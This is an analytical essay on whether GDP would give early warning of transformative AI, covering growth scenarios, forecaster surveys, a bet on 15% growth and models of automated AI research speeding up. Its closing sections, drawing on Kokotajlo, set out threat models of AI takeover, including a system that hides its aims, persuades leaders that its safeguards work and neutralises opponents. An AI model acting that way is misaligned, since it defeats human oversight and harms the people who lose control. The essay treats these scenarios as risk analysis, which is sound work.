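Without AI, growth would be 2%, unemployment 3.8% and labour's share of income 60%. In the extreme scenario, nearly 18% of workers from cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) are unemployed. Total labour income is almost the same as without AI, and nearly all the gain goes to the owners of capital.

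The model assumes strong bottlenecks. It sets a to −1 in Hanson's formula for combining two parts of an economy, so human work caps total output. Growth still reaches 15%. Output in the extreme scenario is only a third higher than without AI, which is within the simple ceiling above for AI doing 30% of the work. Growth is so high because most of this gain arrives within three years. Bottlenecks limit the total gain, but how fast the economy grows on the way there depends on the speed of adoption.

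Korinek and his co-authors report that almost all of the divergence comes after 2027. Their equations imply roughly the following growth in each calendar year:

| Year | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| 2028 | 2% | 4% | 10% |
| 2029 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

At the start of 2028, GDP is about 1% above the path without AI in the modest scenario, 2.5% in the substantial one and 6 to 7% in the extreme one. A policymaker would struggle to tell the first two apart, because the two scenarios differ by about one percentage point of growth in 2027, and revisions have moved the estimate for a single recent quarter by more than that. The extreme path would stand out sooner, since 6% growth over a full year is far outside the normal range. But a government that waited for the full-year figure would get it at the end of January 2028. If it then needed 30 months,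 as in the first invented case at the start, its measure would begin to work in the summer of 2030, after unemployment had reached 11.9%.

The inputs differ between the paths earlier than GDP does. By the start of 2028, AI takes part in about 2% of work on the modest path, 4% on the substantial one and 7% on the extreme one. Korinek and colleagues note that researchers can potentially measure all of their parameters, and expect that the picture may become clearer within a year or two. But the results of adoption surveys would first have to depend much less on how the questions are worded.

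The paper attaches no probabilities to the scenarios. It also leaves out several things that could change the timing, including rapid advances in robotics and any fall in demand caused by job losses. The model is designed so that AI adds little to growth through research. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than without AI, because the model omits important feedback between research and automation. The paper calls this effect "likely a lower bound". More than one outside reviewer raised the same concern, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a simplified web version of the model. Other reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

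### What forecasters expect if AI advances rapidly

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, forecasters with excellent track records and members of the public to forecast the American economy. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities ran the study jointly. The median respondent in every group predicted growth of 2.5% a year, above the 2.0% typical of official and private medium-term forecasts. The economists predicted this even though, on average, they gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030.

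Survey respondents then gave forecasts that assumed rapid AI progress. In that scenario, AI systems outperform all freelance software engineers, paralegals and customer service agents, finish years of research in months or days, and control robots that can help in any home or factory. They do this as cheaply and reliably as people. Respondents were free to assume that regulation or social norms would delay adoption. The economists' median forecast was still growth of only 3.5%, with 55% of adults in the labour force by 2050, down from 62% today. The experts as a whole forecast growth of about 4% and attributed roughly half of the fall in participation, or about ten million jobs, to AI.

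Individual forecasts vary widely under the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about long-run outcomes mainly because they disagree about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, rather than about how quickly AI will improve. More capable AI systems will therefore not resolve this disagreement by themselves. Someone who expects 3.5% growth even in the rapid scenario has little reason to change that forecast when the scenario starts to come true.

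Growth of 3.5% would also be hard to recognise. It is only one percentage point above the same survey's overall forecast, and American output has already grown faster than 3.5% in individual quarters. It is also below Moll and Imas's baseline of 4 to 5%, even though they were arguing against high forecasts. The survey shows that most economists are far from expecting explosive growth, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen, since no one has a track record of forecasting economies with AI systems like those in the rapid scenario.

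### A bet on 15% growth

Moll has bet money on his view. The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records an agreement reached on X in August. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 in total on very fast growth, while Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against it. The fast-growth side wins if American real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its previous peak, which must be at least a year old. A rebound from a recession therefore does not count. Only humans count as persons, even if official statistics later include AI systems in the population.

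The bet settles as soon as BEA publishes a qualifying figure. Otherwise, it settles in early 2034, when BEA publishes its first estimate for the last quarter of 2033. If growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for BEA's third estimate. Later revisions do not change the result. The stakes rise with inflation, and anything MacAskill wins goes to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks.

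At odds of 4 to 1, the fast-growth side breaks even if its chance of winning is 20%. We can infer only that each side found those odds acceptable, not that anyone involved believes the chance is 20%. A dollar would also be worth less to the fast-growth side if it won, because the country would have just become far richer.

A win for the fast-growth side would refute Moll and Imas's forecast, but a loss would prove much less, because Moll could win even if his own baseline were badly wrong. If GDP per person grew by 10% every year from 2027 to 2033, it would nearly double, and he would still win. The extreme Anthropic scenario would just about meet the bet's condition in early 2030. The bet is also useless as a warning, since the fast-growth side can win only after GDP per person has grown by 15%.

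### If AI removes the bottlenecks itself

Critics of this position accept that bottlenecks exist but doubt that they will last. The consultant's case shows why firms would try to remove them. Before AI, halving the interview time saves two hours out of eight, or a quarter of the cost of a report. Once AI has made the writing free, halving the interview time saves half of the remaining cost. The more tasks AI takes over, the more firms gain from automating the next one. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* reports a version of this argument that focuses on workers, in which bottleneck tasks face the highest risk of automation.

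How soon AI could do the remaining tasks is uncertain. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* assumes that the length of task AI can handle doubles every six months. At that rate, AI would need about four years to progress from tasks that take a person one working day to tasks that take a working year. Long projects would then no longer be a bottleneck, though physical work, legal requirements and customers' preference for human contact might still be.

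Growth can also accelerate before full automation. In the model behind Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of economically useful tasks, though growth above 30% requires automating roughly 50 to 70%. As in the extreme Anthropic scenario, the key question is how quickly the economy reaches that level of automation. Economists who expect slow growth have good historical evidence that getting there takes decades, but all of it comes from technologies that could not help with their own adoption.

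Imas himself has examined one way the delay could end. In research reported in EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026), he and his co-authors distinguish AI that is competent at individual tasks from AI that can coordinate work within firms. The second kind could take over part of the reorganisation that Kapoor and colleagues expect to be slow. In the researchers' scenario where AI does all the nonphysical work in science, output doubles in some fields but rises 15-fold in computer science and statistics. The simple ceiling formula gives a doubling where half of the work is physical and a 15-fold rise where about 7% is. AI research belongs to the second group, although it also needs computing power and data.

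Even if the bottlenecks hold for decades, the delay helps only with harms that depend on adoption. An accountant loses work when firms start using AI for accounting, so slow adoption gives a government time to improve unemployment insurance. Jones also lists cyberattacks, biological threats and autonomous weapons among the possible dangers of transformative AI. A criminal group can use a capable system for an attack before most hospitals and banks have bought one. Moll and Imas count cyber incidents among the reasons growth may disappoint, so growth could be slow partly because of events that a government would want to prevent.

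## The argument for a fast transition that starts inside a few AI companies

A company that uses AI to improve its own AI avoids most of the delays described so far, because it doesn't have to persuade customers to buy the output. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers what would happen if leading companies automated their research and development (R&D) this way. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, people from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anton Korinek, whose scenarios for 2030 left out most of the feedback between automation and research. They call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, but think it is consistent with years of AI progress happening in months or less.

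### How the loop works

When AI systems take over research tasks, an AI company gains more research labour. It uses that labour to improve its software, meaning its algorithms, training data and code. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which then improve the software further.

AI systems could do the work of millions of researchers, while leading AI companies now employ thousands. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) a day. In one test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens would provide 20 million working days of research every day, though Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction. The estimate assumes that an AI system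 as good as a human expert would cost about as much to run as today's systems. It also doesn't show that 20 million researchers could all find something useful to do.

Loops that run through hardware are slower. A company can use improved software almost at once, but a better chip design takes years to manufacture, and making more chips may require new factories. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) puts the chance that a loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip design and 80% for chip production by robots, leaving aside regulation and other human decisions to slow things down. The loop most likely to accelerate is therefore also the one that governments would find easiest to see, because it requires building factories and robots, while the software loop could run in existing data centres.

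Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be among the first work that AI takes over. It is mostly digital, it often has clear measures of success, and AI companies know their own work better than anyone else's. Each company also has a strong commercial reason to automate before its rivals do. Because companies use new systems internally before releasing them, a good deal of automation could happen out of public view.

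Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* disputes this order of events. It argues that researchers do much more than reason, since they also have to act on their own initiative and keep track of long projects, and that an AI system that could do all of this could do most other jobs too. That may be right about what AI systems will be able to do. But an AI company could adopt such a system in weeks, while other firms might take years for the reasons in the previous section, so research could still be the first work to change.

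### The condition for acceleration

The usual model of the loop adapts an equation that Charles Jones, the economist behind the "weak links" argument, published in 1995:

**dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ**

A is the quality of the software. Researchers often measure it by how little computing power a company needs to train a system of a given ability. E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ describes how much progress speeds up when labour is added, and β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

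While people do the research, better software doesn't create more researchers, so progress slows unless companies keep hiring. With full automation, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), the same kind of growth as in the earlier lead-time formula, with λ − β in place of B. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1. Forethought explains r as the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If software quality doubles more than once, its next doubling comes sooner than the last.

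Chan and colleagues take their estimates from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which covers computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Ho and Whitfill used the number of papers published in each field to approximate research labour, and compared it with how fast the field's algorithms had improved. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values at which the loop would fizzle out.

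Ho and Whitfill acknowledge several weaknesses in this method. Papers in one field don't capture ideas borrowed from another. For example, the design behind modern language models took an important component from computer vision. For output, they had only an average rate of progress for each field, so they had to assume that rate was constant. The equation describes economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, and it may not work when that number grows a hundredfold.

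They also tried a second method, based on OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. The company's spending on computing power rose about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, and they estimate that language-model software improved about threefold a year. With a two-thirds weight on computing power, these figures imply an r of about 0.96. This points to progress that very slowly fades, whereas the first method points to acceleration. Neither estimate accounts for a shortage of chips.

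Chan and colleagues give reasons why the true value could be lower or higher than the estimates. It could be lower because all the estimates come from years in which companies were rapidly adding computing power, and some of the progress credited to better software may have come from the extra chips. It could be higher because most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better tools. Most also treat a more capable system as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, although even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one brilliant one.

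### From today's pace to ten times as fast

Chan and colleagues average across the three fields and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality raises the pace of progress by 31%, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent rate. Adding up the successive doubling times gives the following path.

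| Months after full automation | Doublings so far | Pace (today = 1) | Time for a year of today's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 12 months |
| 8 | 2 | 1.7 | 7 months |
| 12.5 | 4 | 2.9 | 4 months |
| 15 | 6 | 5.1 | 10 weeks |
| 17 | 9 | 11 | just under 5 weeks |

The pace of AI progress reaches ten times today's after about 1.5 years. One calendar quarter would then bring as much progress as 2.5 years at today's pace. BEA would publish its first estimate of that quarter's GDP about a month later, and by then AI would have advanced by almost another year at today's pace.

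The acceleration is gradual at first. The pace of progress takes more than nine months to double, but later takes less than five months to rise from three times today's pace to ten times. Someone inside the company who measured progress every month would notice the acceleration before its fastest phase, although the first few measurements might look like those from an ordinary good year.

The result depends on r staying at about 1.4 and on no other bottleneck appearing. It also depends on λ and β separately. Economists normally assume that λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time partly duplicate each other's efforts. With λ at 1 and r unchanged, the lead-time formula gives 21 months for the tenfold rise, modestly longer than the 15 it gives for the original numbers. (It gives 15 months instead of 17 because it treats growth as continuous.) Uncertainty about r matters much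 more than this change in λ, because the pace falls instead of rising if r is below 1.

Chan and colleagues' calculation counts time from the point when AI does all the research. They expect AI to automate most of the work within a few years and think full automation in that time is a serious possibility. The calculation also begins at today's pace, so it leaves out any jump that might come from replacing thousands of researchers with millions.

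### When other research and the economy join in

Software research also benefits from progress elsewhere in the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) models an economy in which research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. Better software might speed up chip design, for instance, and better chips might speed up software research. The model also includes an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive, meaning its rate keeps rising, if the loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

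Two feedback loops that are each too weak to accelerate progress alone can do so together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 1% improvement in software raises yearly software progress by 0.8% and yearly chip progress by 0.3%, and that a 1% improvement in chips raises chip progress by 0.8% and software progress by 0.3%. Neither field can accelerate alone, since 0.8 is less than 1. But if both improve by 1%, progress in each rises by 1.1%, and growth speeds up. Forethought reaches a similar conclusion by adding up the values of r. It puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip design together, and about 90% when chip production is included.

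Davidson and colleagues then run a simple simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI progress, assuming that AI does all software research and automates 5% of other sectors. The model reaches a singularity, a date at which its quantities become infinite, within six years. Full automation of software research is a much stronger assumption than the modest 5% elsewhere, and no company has achieved it yet. They find that the result holds despite hard-to-automate tasks if automation advances fast enough. Economists who expect slow growth would reply that automation won't advance that fast, so the simulation doesn't settle the disagreement.

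An economic loop might not be visible in GDP. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which builds on this model, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that "output" can also mean the revenue of a single AI company. The company spends its revenue on chips, the chips improve its AI, and better AI brings in more revenue. They think this loop is already running, and it could speed up AI progress without much effect on the wider economy. Loops through the whole economy would be slower.

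### What could hold research back

Ideas do get harder to find, and keeping up the same rate of progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has taken more and more researchers. This doesn't rule out a software explosion, because r already includes the effect. An r above 1 means the AI workforce grows fast enough to compensate. But r should fall as companies use up the easy gains, and it must eventually drop below 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that, once AI has taken over AI research, software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient before reaching its limits. At the recent rate of tenfold a year for software and hardware combined, that equals 6 to 16 years of progress. If that is right, the limits are too far away to slow progress in time to help governments respond.

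A shortage of computing power could stop the loop much sooner. Researchers test their ideas by training models, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Ho and Whitfill consider a case where computing power and labour can partly replace each other and computing power has two thirds of the weight. This cuts r to a third of its previous value, which puts all their estimates of r below 1.

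Nine doublings of software quality take 17 months with the averages Chan and colleagues use. But if limited computing power cuts λ to a third, each doubling takes 46% longer than the one before, and nine of them take more than 23 years.

Computing power could also put an absolute ceiling on the pace. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a forum post, discusses this case using the formula that Hanson applied to farming and industry, with *a* = −0.2. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress only about 30 times faster than today. The ceiling depends heavily on *a*. With equal weights on labour and computing power, it is 32 times today's pace at −0.2, 4 times at −0.5 and 2 times at −1, so a tenfold acceleration is possible only at the first of these values.

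Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Two versions of their model gave conflicting results. Chan and colleagues interpret this evidence to mean that a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they do. More efficient software isn't enough to solve the problem, because it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and for large runs by the same proportion. Researchers would need to get better at predicting from small experiments what will work at full scale. They can already do this to some extent, and millions of AIs doing research might find better ways.

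Another reason to doubt a fast transition is that a company with a fixed number of chips could find fewer useful software improvements than past trends suggest. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, much of the measured gain from software may come from a handful of changes that work best with a lot of computing power, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But Epoch AI also notes that some earlier analyses underestimated how fast software was improving, and correcting this makes an explosion look more likely.

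Data may be scarce too. Epoch AI thinks better data could account for most of what people call algorithmic progress. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Companies have partly got around this in mathematics and programming, where a model can make many attempts and learn from the ones that pass an automatic check. This method suits AI research fairly well, because an AI system can change a program, run it and measure the result. Biology is harder because the feedback comes from slow, expensive experiments. A data shortage may therefore do more to limit what the resulting AI can do in other fields than to stop the loop.

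Some research tasks may be hard to automate, as the weak-links argument predicts. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that in the standard equation, enough researchers can make up for any lack of ability. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, some tasks always remain for people. If AI can do a share s of the tasks, people and AI together can achieve at most (1/(1 − s))^2.56 times as much research as people alone, however many AI researchers there are. That limit is about 6 times when AI can do half of the tasks and about 370 times when it can do 90%. It is higher than in the consultant's case because doing more of one task can partly make up for doing less of another.

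An explosion is still possible in this model if AI becomes able to do more tasks fast enough to keep raising the ceiling, and becomes efficient enough for a fixed number of chips to supply the extra labour. The slower of the two kinds of progress determines the pace. The returns for both must be above 1 for an explosion. Tadepalli estimates them at 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of simulations that draw the uncertain inputs at random.

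Most of the known uncertainty is about how fast efficiency is improving, since published estimates differ by a factor of ten. An explosion never happens in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it happens in 85% of the fastest fifth. Companies could reduce this uncertainty by publishing better data. However, the 49% estimate may be too high because the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training.

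Long training runs are the last of the main obstacles. A large run can take three months or more, and Chan and colleagues have no direct evidence on how much this would matter. At ten times today's pace, software quality doubles about every two weeks. If improvements could arrive only with a new model every three months, each model would have to be about 100 times better than the last, compared with about 60% better at today's pace. Companies can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained or by training more efficiently, but it is unclear how far either approach can go.

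### Accelerating growth and infinite growth

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that these waiting times change the mathematics. In the standard equation, as in the earlier lead-time formula, accelerating growth always reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord isn't sure anyone in the field expects this in reality. The equation assumes that improvements feed back continuously, but a real loop takes time to complete each round, which Ord calls the generation time.

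The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example of how growth could become infinite in a finite time. Suppose AI systems doing research double the speed of computers in two years. Running on the faster computers, they work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if each round of improvement takes some minimum time, even a single day, only a limited number of rounds fit into any finite period, and growth cannot become infinite no matter how much each round adds.

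Growth can still accelerate. In Ord's example, a measure of AI ability rises by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Someone using the standard equation might conclude that it would reach infinity, but it never would if the pattern continued. A finite stretch of data cannot show which kind of growth is under way.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times, the time each round of improvement takes, could shrink to zero. They range from seconds, for changes to the tools around a model, to decades, for a new way of making chips, and the very short rounds improve only a small part of the system. Ord finds it plausible that progress would speed up while AI shortened each round, settle at a much faster but steady exponential rate, and level off as it approached a limit. If each round brings the same percentage improvement, shortening rounds from three months to one week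 makes progress 13 times faster, but progress doesn't keep accelerating after that. Governments could find this as hard to deal with as growth that accelerates without limit, and the "singularity within six years" is best read as a warning that growth could become extremely fast, not as a predicted date.

### Accelerations that fizzle out

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close the loop is to sustaining itself. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort, which requires an increase of roughly 15% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching to Opus 4.8 would have to make the company's research about 15% more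 productive.

The actual effect seems to be smaller. Anthropic engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive over a period in which the index rose by 16 points. That comes to 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. But they also think the effect of each point is growing, so the latest few points could have had a much larger effect than the average. The loop could therefore cross the threshold soon even if the 9% average is right.

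Crossing it would not guarantee a long acceleration. If AI can improve only some of the processes involved in training a model, the others will limit overall progress. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less with the basic design of models. Some of the easier improvements can also go only so far. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow down again, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

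An acceleration could also stay narrow. AI might become far better at improving algorithms, and at other work with answers that a computer can check, without improving much at the rest of what the economy needs. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. It might bring breakthroughs in mathematics while messier fields hardly changed. But a narrow system could discover a way for AI to learn from much less data, and the acceleration would then spread.

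In a note for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's authors write that they don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Even a short acceleration could matter. On the path in the table above, the company makes more than a year's worth of progress at today's pace in the last two months, and it would keep those gains if the acceleration then stopped.

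## The argument that economic output is the wrong warning signal

If software progress became ten times faster within 17 months, growth figures would arrive too late to be much use. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the AI Impacts search for skipped doublings, thinks they could come too late even if AI improves gradually. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), he argues that there is a good chance the point of no return will come years before world output speeds up. He says it could also come years afterwards, and that his arguments are not conclusive.

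### Two effects with separate delays

In the essay *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argues that people could lose most of their influence over the outcome long before any AI system holds power. In one of his examples, a company has built a superhuman system and keeps it locked away, but nobody knows how to make such a system safe, and rivals who can't be persuaded of the danger are about to build their own.

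In another example, set during a slow takeoff, fairly weak AI systems spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow them down. Growth might already be rising in that case, driven by the same profits that make the systems hard to slow down. Kokotajlo adds that people may lose their influence gradually over several years. The "last useful date" in the response window would then be a period during which action becomes less and less effective.

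Faster growth and a point of no return would both be effects of AI capability. Each needs certain capabilities to exist, and then some time for people or AI systems to use them:

**date growth rises = date of growth-raising capabilities + time to deploy them**

**point of no return = date of dangerous capabilities + time to use them**

Suppose, using invented dates, that AI able to raise growth greatly exists in 2028 but takes eight years to spread through the economy, so growth rises in 2036. AI able to win a political struggle arrives in 2032 and needs only one year to win it. The point of no return is then 2033, three years before growth rises, even though the economically useful AI came first.

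Nobody knows how long deployment would take. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within three years of becoming able to do 90% of them, and a 50% chance that it will within ten. A longer gap would make GDP a worse warning signal, because it would leave more time for something to go wrong before growth rises.

Kokotajlo concludes that anyone who expects the two dates to fall close together has to explain why. That seems right, but it only establishes that either could come first. To show that the point of no return is likely to come first, he needs to describe how that could happen.

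### Ways to lose control before growth rises

Kokotajlo lists eight and says there may be others he hasn't thought of. Only the first two in the table below require a fast transition, though he doesn't sort them by speed.

| Route | What happens before growth rises | Needs a fast transition? |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeoff | AI goes from weak to superhuman at nearly everything | Yes |
| Research outruns deployment | Research tools improve so fast that dangerous systems exist before older, useful ones have spread | Yes |
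| Political or military takeover | AI becomes good enough at politics or war to take power | No |
| Neutralised opposition | An AI system with harmful aims persuades leaders that its safeguards work | No |
| Dismissive people in charge | A company or government that rejects the risks uses AI to win the argument | No |
| Hoarded technology | Rival powers keep their best AI off the market | No |
| Persuasion tools | Propaganda ruins people's ability to reason together about AI | No |
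| Global catastrophe | Someone causes a disaster with AI, deliberately or by accident | No |

AI could influence politics and war before it speeds up the whole economy, partly because new capabilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. To speed up the economy, AI has to do many people's jobs for less than they are paid. But a political faction that wanted a brilliant strategist could find a single system worth a million dollars a day. Speeding up the economy may also require new factories and robots, which take time to build, while some wars and political struggles end within a couple of years.

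Kokotajlo points out that an AI system may not have to take power, because neutralising the advocates of more safeguards would be enough. He adds that many prominent people would probably already be calling these advocates paranoid, so the system would only have to agree.

Hoarding looks less likely than the other slow routes, at least for long. Selling AI services helps pay for the next generation of chips, so a government that kept the best systems to itself would have to find that money elsewhere. But hoarding would cut the link between capability and output most completely, because economists with perfect data on everything sold could still know nothing about the systems that mattered.

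The six slow routes don't require AI progress to speed up, but they do require dangerous uses to come early or useful ones to spread slowly. Christiano expects the reverse, because firms compete to sell each slightly better system. According to Kokotajlo, he and Christiano discussed the essay, and Christiano still expected growth to rise first. One of Christiano's reasons was that AI products will take much less time to develop than earlier products did, so companies could deploy a system widely in the months or years before a much better one replaced it.

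### From 3% growth to 300%

Kokotajlo tells two stories to show that output and technology can move at different speeds. In the first, new technology takes several years to spread widely enough to affect world output. AI companies sell very profitable products, research visibly speeds up, smaller accidents serve as warnings, and everyone is alarmed. Then someone builds a far more capable system that conceals its aims. It can neutralise its opponents much faster than robots and self-driving cars can spread, so the point of no return comes while growth still looks normal. AI research then accelerates sharply. By the time robots are everywhere, much more powerful technology has also arrived, so annual growth jumps from 3% to 300% without a period at 30%.

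If output grew by 300% a year, it would grow by 41% in a single quarter. Nobody could mistake that for noise, but by the time the first estimate came out, the economy would already have grown by more than it normally does in a decade.

This story fails Christiano's doubling test, so it is a fast takeoff by that definition, but Kokotajlo calls it slow. He would judge a takeoff's speed by conditions before the point of no return: whether there are smaller failures to learn from, whether AI systems differ from one another, whether people are worried, whether many projects are close to the lead, and how strange the world has become. These conditions are harder to measure than GDP, but they are more relevant to whether anyone would be ready to act.

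In the second story, measured growth lags behind rapid technological progress. A government takes over the country's major computing centres and, with a leading company, builds a system as capable as a person. It costs $10,000 for each hour of thought, or about $88 million a year to run one copy around the clock. No firm would buy it to do office work, but it is clever enough to neutralise its opponents, and the point of no return soon passes. Afterwards, high costs, scarce computing power and the remaining restrictions hold the economy back, so world output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This meets Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, but the acceleration starts too late to serve as a warning.

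### What the European conquests can and cannot show

Kokotajlo cites the European empires as a precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. He thinks there was little non-Europeans could do by then to change which cultures would dominate the world. Yet world output still seemed to be on the same path as in antiquity, and growth did not really pick up until around 1850. Christiano once described a slow takeoff as the Industrial Revolution made 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, the 150 years between 1700 and 1850 would shrink to between 18 months and 15 years.

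Kokotajlo also writes that most of the conquering happened before growth accelerated, which is doubtful if measured by land. Hoffman, in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, reports that Europeans controlled 35% of the world's land in 1800 and 84% in 1914. Both figures include former colonies and Europe itself, which is 8% of the world's land. On those figures, only about a third of the land Europeans had taken outside Europe by 1914 was under their control in 1800. Hoffman's own recalculation for 1800 gives 36% to 51%, and the highest figure would raise that third to a little over half.

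Historians also disagree about how strong Europe was before it industrialised. Hoffman attributes much of its strength to guns, fortresses and armed ships, which the Portuguese were already using to prey on Asian trade soon after 1500. According to a review of J.C. Sharman's *Empires of the Weak* (2019), Europe had no military edge over Asia or Africa until the Industrial Revolution, and others usually closed any gap quickly. If Sharman is right, in 1700 much of Asia and Africa could still have avoided European conquest, and the precedent applies only to the Americas.

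The Spanish conquests in the Americas show how fast a small force can take over a large state. Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Hoffman describes how Pizarro, with 167 men and no native allies, defeated an Inca bodyguard of 5,000 to 6,000 and captured the emperor. But Cortés had many thousands of native allies, smallpox had killed the Aztec king, and an Inca civil war had just ended when Pizarro arrived. A modest technical advantage was enough to conquer states that were already divided. We can't infer from these two famous successes how often such attempts fail.

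Growth had arguably begun to rise by 1700 as well. The Maddison Project, which compiles historical statistics, estimates that Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. World population growth doubled between the same two periods, from 0.09% to 0.18% a year. After a critic raised these figures, Kokotajlo said he thought the precedent supported his case less than he had believed. He still maintained that an observer would have recognised the new trend only around 1700, when it was already too late.

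### Would a better economic measure help?

The British figures are a reason to watch growth in the leading country instead of the world. If a country produces a quarter of world output and its growth jumps from 2% to 10%, world growth rises by only two percentage points, so the national figure is a much clearer signal. Kokotajlo agrees this is better, but thinks most of his points still hold. A hoarded or very expensive AI system wouldn't show up in the leading country's GDP either.

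Kokotajlo also accepts that profitable weaker systems would probably alert people before the point of no return, as happens in his own story about 300% growth. He considers the market value of leading AI companies a significantly better measure than world output. He therefore argues against GDP as the warning signal, but leaves open that people could see the transition coming in other ways.

A harder objection is that AI can be useful to the economy in many more ways than it can be catastrophic, so some of the useful applications should come first. Kokotajlo replies that growth may not accelerate until AI has automated roughly 30% of the tasks people do, and that by then AI could probably also cause at least one kind of point of no return.

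That reply depends on how quickly automation happens. By the ceiling formula used earlier for weak links, doing 30% of all work for free raises output by at most 43%. Over 20 years, that gain would add no more than 1.8 percentage points a year to growth, which would be easy to miss at first. Over five years, it would add about seven points a year, and growth would look unusual well before AI reached 30% of tasks.

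The argument also depends on what counts as an acceleration. Kokotajlo has said he means world growth of perhaps 9% a year or more. World growth of 6% would be far outside recent experience, and a government could decide to act on it. The claim that the point of no return may come before 9% growth is much easier to defend than the claim that it may come before any visible change.

### How GDP treats goods that become very cheap

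GDP can also understate technical change that happens in the open. In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, Wentworth (2021) notes that American real GDP has grown only about sixfold since 1960. He guesses that in 1960 a modern laptop, smartphone or internet connection would have cost at least a hundred times an average person's annual income, if anyone could have made one at all. He attributes the modest GDP growth to the way statisticians add up goods using their prices, which gives almost no weight to a good that becomes almost free.

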